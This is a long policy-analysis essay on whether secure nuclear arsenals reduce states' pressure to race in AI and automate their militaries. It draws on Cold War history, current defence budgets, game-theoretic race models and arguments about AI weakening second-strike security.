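In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy argues that money gives little power over a nuclear state, which would make even a gap of 23 to 1 matter less. He calls the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear states "extremely mixed", and says even that is generous. North Korea has held out against a far larger economic gap. He also mentions Vietnam and the Taliban, which defeated the United States despite its huge technological advantage. Neither had nuclear weapons, so their victories suggest that wealth is hard to turn into political control in general. He concedes, though, that AI might produce forms of competition that bypass nuclear weapons altogether.

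The end of the Cold War offers a counterexample. In the first half of 1990 the Soviet Union ran a deficit of nearly $12 billion in its Western-currency payments. That July, Gorbachev agreed that a reunited Germany could belong to NATO, and in September West Germany promised 12 billion marks towards the cost of bringing Soviet troops home from East Germany, along with an interest-free loan of 3 billion. Soviet leaders had regarded control of East Germany as vital for forty years. Gorbachev had already ruled out using force to keep it, and the money probably affected the timing and terms more than the outcome. But a nuclear state gave up its most important foreign position without anyone having to threaten it, at a time when it badly needed a richer state's money.

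The record of failed coercion may be the wrong evidence, because it consists mostly of cases in which a rich state demanded something, a nuclear state refused, and the rich state punished it. It leaves out cases in which a government that needed money or technology made concessions before anyone demanded them.

### Dependence on foreign AI, chips and finance

Dependence could build up through ordinary purchases. Suppose a nuclear state cannot build the best AI systems and buys access from abroad. Its tax office, hospitals and factories start to rely on the service, and domestic firms that might have offered an alternative lose their customers and then their engineers. Some years later, a foreign company sets the price, decides when the service changes and chooses which uses to forbid. Ministers avoid quarrelling with that company's government because they fear losing the service. None of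 these steps looks like an attack that nuclear weapons could deter.

The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar pattern in 1945. During the 1930s Nazi Germany bought so much of what Bulgaria and its neighbours exported that farmers and merchants there had their own reasons to want good relations with Germany. Germany gained influence because it could stop buying, and it usually did not have to threaten to do so.

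AI supply chains have several points where one country or company could do the same. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments have shown they will use such positions. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, and Binder mentions that it briefly put export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a few days after its release.

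Finance works in much the same way, as Britain found at Suez. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which they could do only because Russia had kept them in Western currencies and institutions. The freeze helped to push Russia towards China, which now supplies much of its electronics and machinery and buys a large part of its oil. Russia has a nuclear arsenal and China did not coerce it, but it is becoming China's junior partner because it has few other places to trade.

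A supplier's influence over a dependent country also has limits. China accounts for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade, and in February 2017 it stopped buying North Korean coal for the rest of the year. That September North Korea carried out its largest nuclear test. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will defy even a supplier it cannot replace, which also limits what sanctions can achieve against nuclear states. The supplier has more influence when survival is not at stake, as is the case for most government decisions, from technical standards to votes at the United Nations.

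A state can also spread its risks by buying from several countries or by running openly downloadable AI models, since no supplier can withdraw a copy the government already has on its own computers. France's classified supercomputer and its agreement with Mistral serve the same purpose. These measures cost money, and the state may have to accept weaker systems than its rivals use. They also require people who can build and run AI, even in a state that wants to delegate slowly, because without them it will end up using whatever a foreign supplier chooses to sell.

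## Does a secure arsenal reduce the incentive to automate?

Even if a nuclear state could survive adopting AI slowly, its government might hurry anyway. The nuclear reply therefore holds only if governments with secure arsenals feel less pressure to automate than they would without them. British and French ministers do not talk as if their arsenals reduce this pressure, and neither did Marshal Ogarkov. An arsenal affects a government's choices in several ways at once, and one of them makes automation more attractive.

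### Relief, substitution and displacement

The argument that a secure arsenal reduces the incentive to automate depends on the arsenal easing the pressure to compete. A state that does not fear conquest can wait until a technology has proved itself and let its rivals make the early mistakes.

Substitution happens when a government relies on nuclear weapons for missions that would otherwise require soldiers, tanks and ships. It then needs fewer conventional forces, including automated ones. It may feel as threatened as before, but it has found a cheaper way to meet the threat.

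Displacement, however, increases the incentive to automate. If neither of two rivals can win a nuclear war, extra warheads are worth little to them, so they compete in conventional arms, where an advantage still matters. AI is one of the most promising sources of such an advantage.

A little arithmetic shows how these effects can offset one another. The yearly value to a state of automating its conventional forces is roughly:

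w × L × d

Here w is the chance of a conventional war in a given year, L is the loss from defeat, and d is how much automation lowers the chance of defeat. Relief reduces L, substitution reduces w because the nuclear threat deters some conventional attacks, and displacement raises w because limited wars become safer to start.

Suppose a state without nuclear weapons has a 1 per cent chance of war each year, and defeat would mean conquest, a loss of 100. If automation cuts the chance of defeat by 20 percentage points, it reduces the state's expected loss by 0.01 × 100 × 0.2 = 0.2 a year. Suppose a secure arsenal then limits the loss from defeat to a border province, a loss of 10, but the chance of war rises to 4 per cent. Automation now reduces the expected loss by 0.04 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.08 a year, less than half as much. The arsenal would increase the incentive to automate only if the chance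 of war rose above 10 per cent.

The same calculation gives a different result for the United States. Oceans protect it from invasion, and in the wars its forces prepare for, over Taiwan or the Baltic states, it risks losing allies and influence rather than its own territory. Its L might be 10 with or without nuclear weapons, so any rise in the chance of limited war makes automation more valuable. A secure arsenal should therefore reduce the incentive to automate most in states with powerful hostile neighbours and least in the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry.

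### Replacing soldiers with nuclear weapons

The best-known case of substitution is the New Look, the defence policy President Eisenhower adopted in 1953. The Korean War had just ended, and he wanted forces the country could afford for decades. The National Security Council's policy paper (1953) aimed to meet the Soviet threat and to avoid seriously weakening the American economy. It gave priority to "inflicting massive retaliatory damage by offensive striking power". Historians at the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986) wrote that this emphasis came at the expense of balanced conventional forces.

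Time magazine reported plans to cut the Army from 1,343,000 people to 1,000,000 and add 14,000 to the Air Force over 18 months. The armed forces as a whole would lose 403,000 people, about one in eight.

The New Look reduced the number of soldiers without slowing automation. Eisenhower's military chiefs thought the country most needed air defence at home and the ability to retaliate. In the following years the United States built SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar reports on approaching bombers and could steer interceptor aircraft towards them. It was one of the largest computing projects of its time. A government that relies on nuclear weapons may neglect technology for its infantry while automating the defence of its bombers and missiles.

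The 1953 policy paper already warned that once both superpowers could devastate each other, the American nuclear threat would do less to deter small attacks, and that such an attack could grow into a general war. Eisenhower's successor, John F. Kennedy, shared this worry and raised the number of combat-ready Army divisions from 11 to 16.

Russia went through a similar cycle after 1991, though starting from weakness. Minic (2025) finds that between 1993 and 2003 Russian military theorists extended nuclear deterrence to conventional wars of any size and accepted that Russia might use nuclear weapons first. They had reason to worry, because in one General Staff scenario an enemy using only conventional weapons destroyed a quarter of Russia's strategic forces in the Far East in three days. As its income recovered, Russia bought precision missiles and better air defences, and its 2014 military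 doctrine added a category of "non-nuclear deterrence".

These cases give the nuclear reply some support. Both countries let their conventional forces decline for years, and nobody invaded them. But neither left its forces in that state once it could afford an alternative, and Russian planners, at least, were plainly not reassured by their arsenal.

### The stability–instability paradox

The worry that motivated Kennedy is known as the stability–instability paradox, and the same logic makes gradual encroachment tempting. In 1954 the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart suggested that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. Glenn Snyder put the idea in its standard form in a 1965 essay, arguing that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable the balance is at lower levels of violence.

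The stability-instability paradox predicts that secure nuclear rivals will automate their conventional forces more. If their nuclear arsenals cancel each other out, the result of a limited war depends on conventional strength, and both sides expect more limited wars. Each side also fights for stakes below national survival, so its public will tolerate few casualties, which makes it attractive to replace soldiers with machines. Using machines may also make incidents easier to contain. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and resumed its flights. If the collision had killed an American crew, the pressure to retaliate would have been much greater.

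Snyder was less certain than his readers remember. In *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, points out that Snyder's essay added "but one could argue precisely the opposite". A small war between nuclear states might escalate step by step, and fear of this could deter the small war too. Krepon also doubts that the Cold War nuclear balance felt stable to the people in it, since Washington and Moscow saw greater dangers as their competition sped up. If so, they had reason to compete in nuclear and conventional arms at once.

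Krepon thinks the danger is greatest early in a nuclear rivalry. The worst American–Soviet crises, in Korea, Berlin and Cuba, came within about fifteen years, before the two sides had learned tacit rules. If that pattern were general, displacement would fade with time, but India and Pakistan do not fit it. Their deepest strikes on each other came in 2019 and 2025, more than twenty years after their nuclear tests. After the fighting in May 2025, Pakistan announced a separate command for conventionally armed missiles, and India used emergency purchasing rules to buy drones. This is close to the paradox's prediction that two states that deter each other from using nuclear weapons will each look for a better way to fight without them.

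### How nuclear and non-nuclear states are automating

The United States has the least reason of any state to fear conquest, yet it has the largest military automation programme. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $225 million and slightly more than the request for the whole Marine Corps. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the administration proposed more than $74 billion for all drone and counter-drone technology, three times the 2026 level. Another $29.5 billion would pay for secure data centres and AI supercomputers, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026).

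These are requests, and the money for the autonomous warfare group depended mostly on a special budget bill. But American lawmakers have not treated nuclear weapons as a reason to spend less on autonomous ones, and the objections in Congress were mainly about method. Armed services leaders such as Senator Roger Wicker warned against reorganising the military around autonomy without a clear strategy that included ethical oversight. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the military for buying new technology too slowly and for a "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields". It recommended about $92 billion more than the regular request for priorities that included drones and nuclear modernisation.

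Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon has also pressed its suppliers to relax their limits on military use. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop certain restrictions on its model Claude, and The Cipher Brief connects that dispute with the Pentagon's decision to label some American AI firms supply-chain risks.

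Other countries publish less, and their announcements are hard to compare. The table gives a rough picture.

| State | Own nuclear weapons | Signs of military automation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | $54.6 billion requested for autonomous warfare in 2027; new command announced |
| China | Yes | AI-driven or "intelligentised" warfare in official strategy since 2019; uncrewed aircraft and submarines on parade in 2025 |
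| Russia | Yes | More than 1.5 million drones produced in 2024, by President Putin's count; separate drone branch since 2025 |
| India | Yes | Defence AI agency since 2019, with about $14 million a year at first |
| Pakistan | Yes | Air force AI centre since 2020; large drone attacks on India in May 2025 |
| Ukraine | No | About 2.2 million drones produced in 2024, by its own count; separate drone branch since 2024 |
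| Turkey | No, but a NATO member | Armed drones sold to more than 30 countries; uncrewed jet fighter first flown in 2022 |

Drones are an imperfect measure of delegation to AI. People steer most Russian and Ukrainian drones by radio, and if software takes over at all, it does so only for the last stretch of the flight, when jamming cuts the link. Still, both armies have been adding this software as quickly as they can, because jamming defeats many drones that lack it.

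Nuclear status explains little of this pattern. Russia and Ukraine are the most useful comparison because they are fighting the same war and only Russia has nuclear weapons. If a secure arsenal greatly reduced the pressure to automate, Russia should have automated much more slowly than Ukraine, which is at real risk of conquest. Russia was somewhat slower, and it created its drone branch more than a year later, but Ukraine was short of shells and soldiers and had more need of a cheap replacement. The comparison is also limited because Russia is trying to take territory, and an arsenal that protects its homeland does not help its infantry advance. An arsenal reduces the pressure to automate only for a state that is content to keep what it has.

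China is a useful case because its arsenal has grown and its second strike has almost certainly become more secure. SIPRI's estimate of its stockpile has risen by more than three-quarters since the start of 2021, when it was about 350 warheads. If a more secure arsenal eased the pressure to compete, China should have become more patient about conventional technology over those years, but there is no sign that it did. China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that its armed forces were spending at least $1.6 billion a year, but that estimate is too old to show the present level.

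India comes closest to fitting the argument that a secure arsenal slows automation. It set aside little for military AI in 2019, despite bordering two nuclear-armed rivals. But it also has well over a million soldiers, relatively low labour costs and a slow purchasing system, which explain the delay at least as well as its arsenal does. India moved faster after the fighting in May 2025, which suggests that fighting changes a government's pace more than nuclear security does.

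Turkey shows that a state can automate early without a nuclear arsenal or a war of survival, even under American nuclear protection. It wanted an arms industry that other governments could not cut off, and it found export customers.

The comparison cannot show how fast the nuclear states would have automated without their arsenals, because no non-nuclear country is as rich as the United States or as large as China. Nuclear weapons may have relieved some of the pressure to automate, and the three biggest military powers would have moved even faster without them. But relief of that size would do little to support the nuclear reply, which depends on an effect large enough to let a government hold back.

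### Caution inside nuclear forces

The evidence on nuclear systems fits the reply somewhat better. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. A decade later the US military was asking for tens of billions of dollars for uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles.

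Horowitz offers the fullest explanation of when states will take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. His account rests on the gap between how well people think a technology works and how well it does work, which changes over three stages:

- **Automation bias.** Early enthusiasm runs ahead of performance, and people trust the machine over their own judgement. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice when other instruments showed it was wrong.
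- **Trust gap.** After disappointments or accidents, people trust the technology less than they should. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were available, which probably hurt their army's performance.
- **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

Horowitz thinks automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, poses the greatest danger to nuclear stability. There are too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so developers would have to use simulated ones, and officers might trust its warnings anyway. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack. An officer who trusted the machine more might have passed it on. Too little trust, which Horowitz calls the trust gap, is also a problem,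 because a good warning system could detect an error or give leaders more time, and a military that distrusted it would lose those benefits. Horowitz adds that a little distrust may help guard against automation bias.

He presents the stages as a rough model. Individuals and armies pass through them at different speeds, and one bad accident can reverse adoption. The risk is greatest when a system is good enough to excite its users but still unreliable. A state that can wait five years may therefore skip the period of automation bias and learn from its rivals' accidents, and a secure second strike could give it that time.

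Horowitz bases his claim about confidence on a tradeoff in which AI can offer speed and endurance but is less reliable. A state that expects its missiles to survive an attack needs the speed less, so it has little reason to accept the lower reliability. A state that fears losing its arsenal or its leaders in the first minutes of a war may prefer a machine that sometimes fails to a human response that comes too late. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would therefore find automation more tempting. A 2022 North Korean law is consistent with this suggestion because it calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system, though it does not make clear whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike.

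Russia fits the theory least well of Horowitz's examples, because it has the world's largest nuclear stockpile but has still shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-armed underwater drone. Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested Poseidon. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its conventional weakness, which makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is a different cause from doubt about whether its arsenal would survive. Putin's own explanation is closer to the theory, since he presented Poseidon in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences.

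The Soviet Perimeter system, which Western writers call Dead Hand, is better evidence. It entered service in the mid-1980s, when the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads but feared that a sudden strike could kill its leaders. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched the system on, sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one and the link to the leadership was dead, the system passed launch authority to a junior officer in a protected bunker, so the final step still depended on a person.

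The same paper also identifies a reason to automate that a secure second strike does not remove. A machine does not weigh the consequences of carrying out a nuclear threat, so automation may make a suicidal threat easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British MPs and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, with Russia making different kinds of threat to keep NATO out. They found some evidence that people took an automated nuclear threat more seriously than one that humans would carry out, though the results were not consistent across the three groups. The experiment measured how people react to threats, so it does not show that any government would build such a system, but it suggests that a state with a secure arsenal might still automate part of it to coerce others.

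Regime type could also explain interest in automation. Horowitz argues that autocrats may want machines in the chain of command because they distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch. Russia and North Korea are autocracies, so their interest in automation could come from fear of their officers rather than fear of a first strike. Democracies with secure arsenals, such as the United States, don't help separate the two explanations, because both predict caution. Militaries may also be cautious simply because any military wants firm control of a weapon that could destroy its own country. Horowitz admits that it is too early to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

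Automating conventional forces may also lead a government to handle its nuclear weapons less cautiously, even if it keeps AI out of launch decisions. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing so quickly that they have no time to decide about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this could push them to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, or to give local commanders advance authority to fire. The risk is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites and radio links, because a conventional attack on these shared systems would also weaken nuclear command.

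## Why secure nuclear powers call AI competition existential

Many American officials and experts describe AI as a race that their country must win. Yet according to the theory of the nuclear revolution, the United States should be able to watch China's progress in AI fairly calmly, because oceans and a secure arsenal protect it.

### What leaders and experts have said

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at every cognitive task. The Manhattan Project began because American leaders feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so the comparison implies that coming second would be a disaster.

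President Trump talks more about victory than about disaster. In July 2025 he told a summit in Washington that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. In September 2026, while playing down calls for slower AI development, he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the slogan as part of a story about racing that has taken hold in the United States. Vice President JD Vance came closer to talking about survival when he asked, in a May 2025 *New York Times* interview, whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI if they paused and China did not.

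*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the most explicit claim that AI competition is existential. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the series as reportedly influential in American policy circles and quotes its warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would overturn the nuclear balance because it could find submarines and mobile missiles and build defences strong enough to stop any missiles that survived an attack.

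Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. In November 2023 he voiced a more specific worry, about dependence rather than conquest, when he called foreign dominance of AI within Russia unacceptable and complained that Western systems ignored Russian culture.

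Chinese leaders also describe AI as a field of competition, but they do not usually present it as a fight for survival with a single winner. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that AI would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. More recent statements emphasise practical use. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and firms use AI, rather than for building AGI first. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned against letting AI become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for cooperation.

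Some Chinese companies are bolder. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The government could also have unannounced plans. Rendall and colleagues judge only China's public behaviour, which does not look to them like an attempt to beat the United States to superintelligence.

### Why the Cold War powers kept competing

Stephen Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* describes a similar puzzle in ordinary defence policy. Walt had taught the theory of the nuclear revolution for years and still accepted its core logic. But the United States, which could devastate any attacker, also keeps a large navy, air force and army because its leaders think national security requires them.

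*Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four books that try to explain such behaviour. *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, and *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), by Brendan Green, deal most directly with the arms race. Lieber, Press and Green all accept that nuclear weapons have made war between great powers less likely, and ask why the rivalry continued anyway.

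Lieber and Press argue that states struggle to build an arsenal that could survive any conceivable attack, and that new technology can make a safe arsenal vulnerable again. A vulnerable arsenal is dangerous to its owner. The small Soviet force of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but if war had broken out, the United States would have had a strong reason to destroy that force at once. So governments keep working on their arsenals in case an adversary learns how to find them. Lieber and Press list AI, better sensors and more accurate weapons among the technologies now weakening the nuclear stalemate.

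Drawing on declassified records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, Green argues that the United States could gain from competition even if neither side could win a nuclear war. A state that is better than its rival at producing some kind of military power can strengthen deterrence, make the rival spend money on catching up, and perhaps force it to change its wider strategy. American negotiators pursued the same advantage in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where they tried to restrain the Soviet Union's capacity to build large numbers of missiles while protecting the American lead in quality. All three presidents also used arms control to fend off domestic demands for less competition.

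Defenders of the theory of the nuclear revolution often answer that they were advising states how to behave, not predicting what they would do. This may be a sound defense of the theory, but it does not support the nuclear reply, which depends on what governments do.

Avey thinks the pressure varies widely between states. He finds British and French nuclear policy fairly close to what the theory predicts, and the United States unusual. The United States has promised nuclear protection to more allies and worked harder to stop others from getting the bomb than any other country, even though its homeland is safer from conventional attack than that of any other nuclear state. One possible explanation is that a country which dominates its own region will also seek nuclear dominance, because nuclear weapons are the only remaining threat to its survival. In that case, China may behave the same way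 as it grows. Another is that America's liberal tradition makes its people feel insecure in a world with illiberal states, which would make American alarm a poor guide to how other nuclear powers will react to AI.

### Testing the explanations on AI

Doubts about the arsenal do not seem to be the main cause of the alarm, because Americans have been the loudest and their forces are not the most vulnerable. Russia and China have more reason to worry, since Avey notes that the United States has greatly improved its ability to attack nuclear forces over the past thirty years. Both have responded mainly with nuclear weapons. China has built silos and warheads, and Russia has developed new delivery systems such as Poseidon. American officials could fear a future loss of security, as Aschenbrenner did. But when Trump and his administration explain why the country must win, they talk about technological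 leadership and dominance and hardly mention submarines.

The fear of a sudden and decisive lead is harder to test, because a government might hold it and keep quiet. But it should still affect what the government does. A state that expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world would keep its research secret, guard the technology closely and perhaps threaten to attack a rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues do not see secrecy or controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip exports, and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought its survival depended on winning the race would be unlikely to allow those sales.

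That evidence describes governments as they are now. Most policymakers have never seen anything like superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss it as science fiction. Their attitude could change quickly if a rival's AI began to improve itself rapidly, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a much smaller shift in the balance of power.

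Commitments to allies help explain which countries compete. Francis Gavin, another of the writers in Avey's review, argues that few allies would have believed the American promise to defend them if the United States had accepted nuclear parity with the Soviet Union. A country that protects dozens of others needs more military strength than its own defence requires, which fits the enormous American programme of autonomous weapons. These commitments do less to explain why people say survival is at stake, since even the loss of Taiwan and its chip factories would not lead to an invasion of the United States.

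Green's argument about the gains from competition suggests that American leaders would treat an AI lead as an asset they can use or trade. Consistent with this, Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Soviet Union's exhaustion in the 1980s also gives American officials some reason to believe that a technological race can wear a rival down. It is less clear that an AI lead would win many concessions. Avey cites a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that nuclear weapons, and even nuclear superiority, help a state deter threats but not force others to change their behaviour.

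The remaining explanation is that the language of survival is useful in domestic politics. If so, people who want money or freedom from regulation should use it most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's argument that rules on copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". When the commission recommended its Manhattan Project, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon.

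People can benefit from a belief and still hold it sincerely, and the belief can still be true. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, but he also argued that the government, rather than start-ups, should control the final stages of AGI development, which few technology companies wanted to hear. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that democracies must reach powerful AI before authoritarian states, but in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. Silicon Valley did not influence Putin's remarks.

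Avey reviews writers who also rejected bureaucratic self-interest as an explanation for the Cold War arms race, but Green had records of what presidents said in private. Historians do not yet have such records for AI. On the public evidence, domestic politics best explains the dramatic wording, while alliances and the hope of gaining an advantage explain much of the competition itself. None of these motives depends on a fear of conquest, so a secure arsenal does little to weaken them.

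### A model of a race without a second strike

A different explanation is that rivals are caught in a situation where racing is the rational choice even if both expect it to end badly. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets this out in a model of two states that are each close to building AGI. One deploys it first and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

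Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

V is the value of a working AGI, and S is the follower's share of it. π is the chance that the AGI does what its makers intend. If it doesn't, there is a catastrophe in which each state loses D. The leader also pays I, the cost of deployment.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it does not affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow. Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. If V is 20, the leader can expect 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower −20. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Raising D to 1,000 does not change this preference, because leading then gives −194 and following gives −200.

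In this example, each state prefers to deploy first once V passes 12.5, but deployment isn't worth the expected loss until V reaches 37.5. Tan calls the gap between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the gap because it raises the upper threshold but not the lower one.

He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds its fire survives. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason both sides have to wait. He argues that the AI race lacks this restraint because there is no credible second strike, and the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, including the military.

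Tan's model assumes that the game ends when one state deploys AGI, so the follower never gets a chance to threaten anything. The reply from nuclear deterrence is that a rival with missile submarines at sea can still destroy the deploying state's cities the same day.

Giving the follower a second strike removes only part of the problem. In Tan's equations, a follower whose rival succeeds misses out on the prize but suffers no separate loss from conquest. If we add such a loss and set it at 10, each state prefers to lead once V passes 2.5. A secure second strike would remove the threat of conquest and raise that threshold back to 12.5, reducing the pressure to hurry. The entire gap between 12.5 and 37.5 would remain, because it comes from the unequal division of the gains.

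A larger share for the follower does close the gap, as the same numbers show:

| Follower's share of the value | V above which each state prefers to lead | V above which leading is worth its expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Tan proposes treaties that would guarantee the loser part of the winnings. Davidson questions how long a leader could keep its technology to itself, which suggests that the loser might get some of the same gains by copying, without a treaty.

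The model also assumes that the United States and China are already racing. Tan contrasts it with work by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. They model the earlier decision about whether to race at all, and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Much therefore depends on whether the race has already begun. Tan acknowledges other simplifications, including that there are only two players and that both would suffer equally from a catastrophe. The model shows how rational states could end up racing towards a disaster, but it is not evidence that they are doing so.

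### The case for racing and its three dangers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the case for it. Supporters of racing believe AGI will soon be feasible, and that whoever controls it first will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. They think every nation's security therefore depends on who wins, and that at least one rival is racing or will race. If they are right, two rival states face a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's illustration, each state scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but if only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0, so racing gives a state the higher score whatever the other does.

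The nuclear reply is an argument against the belief that the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that without such an advantage, losing the race would be much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate the others and they might catch up.

Supporters also make arguments that do not depend on a foreign threat. AGI could speed up medicine and economic growth, and delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may also need advanced systems to learn how to control them, so slowing AI down could slow safety work too. Aschenbrenner combined safety with rivalry. He thought a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to make superintelligence safe, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

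Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States could lose a race, that the race could provoke a war, and that any winner might lose control of the superintelligence it had built. They consider this last danger potentially the worst because it could threaten everyone's survival.

Their argument about war bears most directly on nuclear deterrence. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so rivals may reach very different conclusions about who is stronger, and each might go to war expecting to win. A race would also encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and would spread the fear that an arsenal is about to become vulnerable. Even an unfounded fear could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. Racing could thus weaken the security that nuclear weapons provide, which is supposed to make racing unnecessary.

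The same paper also suggests that the rivalry may stop short of open war, since it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. If so, a second-strike capability protects a state's data centres as well as its territory. This makes preventive war less likely, but it also means that neither side can easily stop the other from racing.

Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan requires too much of both governments. China would have to stand by while the United States built superintelligence, and then accept American terms or suffer a defeat that the United States could inflict with tolerable losses. Washington would have to use its lead to work on safety, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers want. Rendall and colleagues would prefer the two countries to work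 together on safety research. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to lose control of a warhead. They think the same logic applies to AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but they do not think China is certain to, and they expect American behaviour to influence its choice. Rendall and colleagues fear that if the American story about a race takes hold, China may feel compelled to join one.

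## How AI could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy

The last premise of the nuclear reply is that AI will not take away the secure second strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours they expected this premise to hold unless AI advances very suddenly. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, disagrees. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could make military engineering so cheap that a country with a large lead in AI could afford everything it needs to disarm a nuclear rival. Most of the relevant facts are secret, so both sides rely on published physics, Cold War history and rough estimates.

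### How close to perfect an attack must be

A splendid first strike has to destroy practically every enemy weapon within minutes. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 separate targets. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one would probably survive.

| Chance against each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
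|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

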